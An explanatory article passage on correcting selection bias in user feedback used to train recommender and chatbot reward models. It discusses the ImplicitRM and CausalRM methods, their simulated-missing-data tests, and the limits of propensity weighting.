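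Without random ratings, errors in the propensities are hard to detect. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) described checking propensities as an open problem when selection causes the bias. *USM* (2024) dealt with real missing answers on a live recommendation service, using a model of who submits in-app surveys to correct predictions of what people would answer. In live tests, the share of survey answers reporting sexual content fell by 1.44% and the share reporting inappropriate content fell by 3.53%. These results are useful, but the main measures still came from people who answered surveys.

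### Reward models that allow for missing feedback

Many signals used to train reward models, such as copying a reply, have no negative counterpart, and satisfied users can also stay silent. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, assumes that users copy a reply only if they like it and are inclined to act.

The method trains two predictors together. One estimates the probability *y* that the user likes a reply, and the other estimates the probability *t* that the user will act. For a reply that nobody copied, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

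$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

Suppose *y*, the probability that a user liked a reply, is 70%. If the reply is a factual answer, which 60% of users who liked it would copy, the absence of a copy lowers that probability to 48%. If the reply is part of a casual conversation, where only 5% of users who liked it would copy it, the probability falls to 69%. The reward model then learns from these probabilities instead of treating every uncopied reply as bad.

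Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But researchers can measure only the product of *y* and *t* directly from the logs. If users copy a certain kind of reply 3.5% of the time, it might be that 70% like it and 5% of those copy it, or that 7% like it and half of those copy it. The method has to use patterns in the text to separate the two, and it assumes that, for a given prompt and reply, liking the reply does not affect the inclination to act.

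The tests used three public datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain a judgement of every reply. The researchers reduced these judgements to "liked" or "not liked" and treated them as the truth. They then simulated missing feedback by randomly choosing which users would respond, with a probability that depended on the true judgement, and hiding all the other labels. They left the test data complete.

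The table shows how much of the variation in the true judgements each method explained, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Ordinary weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and helped little on the other datasets. According to the researchers, this is because it still counts a lack of feedback as dislike, and changing a wrong label's weight doesn't correct the label. The problem affects hearts and copies more than thumbs data, because users can show dislike by clicking thumbs down.

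In further tests, Wang and colleagues varied the share of liked replies that led to a copy from 10% to 90%. Even 10% is far above the rate at which Meta AI users gave hearts, which was one message in a thousand. It is encouraging that ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when feedback was scarcest, but nobody has shown that the advantage holds at real click rates. The method also assumes that every copy means approval, although a user might copy a bad answer to complain about it.

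*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, also March 2026) addresses that last problem. Its method weights each rating by the inverse of its propensity and adds a correction for clicks that don't reflect what the user thinks. The paper reports that chatbots trained with the resulting reward models improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests. The datasets it lists are the same three that ImplicitRM used. They contain judgements of replies but no record of real users who stayed silent, so the missing feedback was presumably artificial here too.

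Simulations are a reasonable first test, because researchers can measure an error only if they know the correct answer. But the researchers also choose the rule that decides which ratings go missing, and real users may follow a different one. The Yahoo study suggests a better test. A chatbot company could train a reward model on ordinary clicks, then check its predictions against ratings from randomly selected sessions.

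### Errors that weights leave in place

Weighting each rating by the inverse of its response probability corrects only for who answered, even if the probabilities are exactly right. If a tenant gives the chatbot a low rating because her flat is cold, a weight of 100 makes that rating stand for 100 sessions but doesn't remove the effect of the cold. A company could give less weight to ratings from people who seem tired or upset, but it would then undercount sessions in which the chatbot upset them.

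Information effects can remain even when every user responds. Suppose all users rate a piece of advice immediately after receiving it and 90% give it a thumbs-up, but a month later only 60% still think it was useful. Every response propensity is 100%, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 90%. To correct it, the company needs later ratings from at least some of those users.

Weighting can make credit misassignment less frequent, but it doesn't correct the ratings that are misassigned. If users are three times as likely to rate a farewell as any other reply, giving those ratings a third of the weight stops farewells from dominating the training data. But each thumbs-up on a farewell still credits the farewell for the whole conversation.
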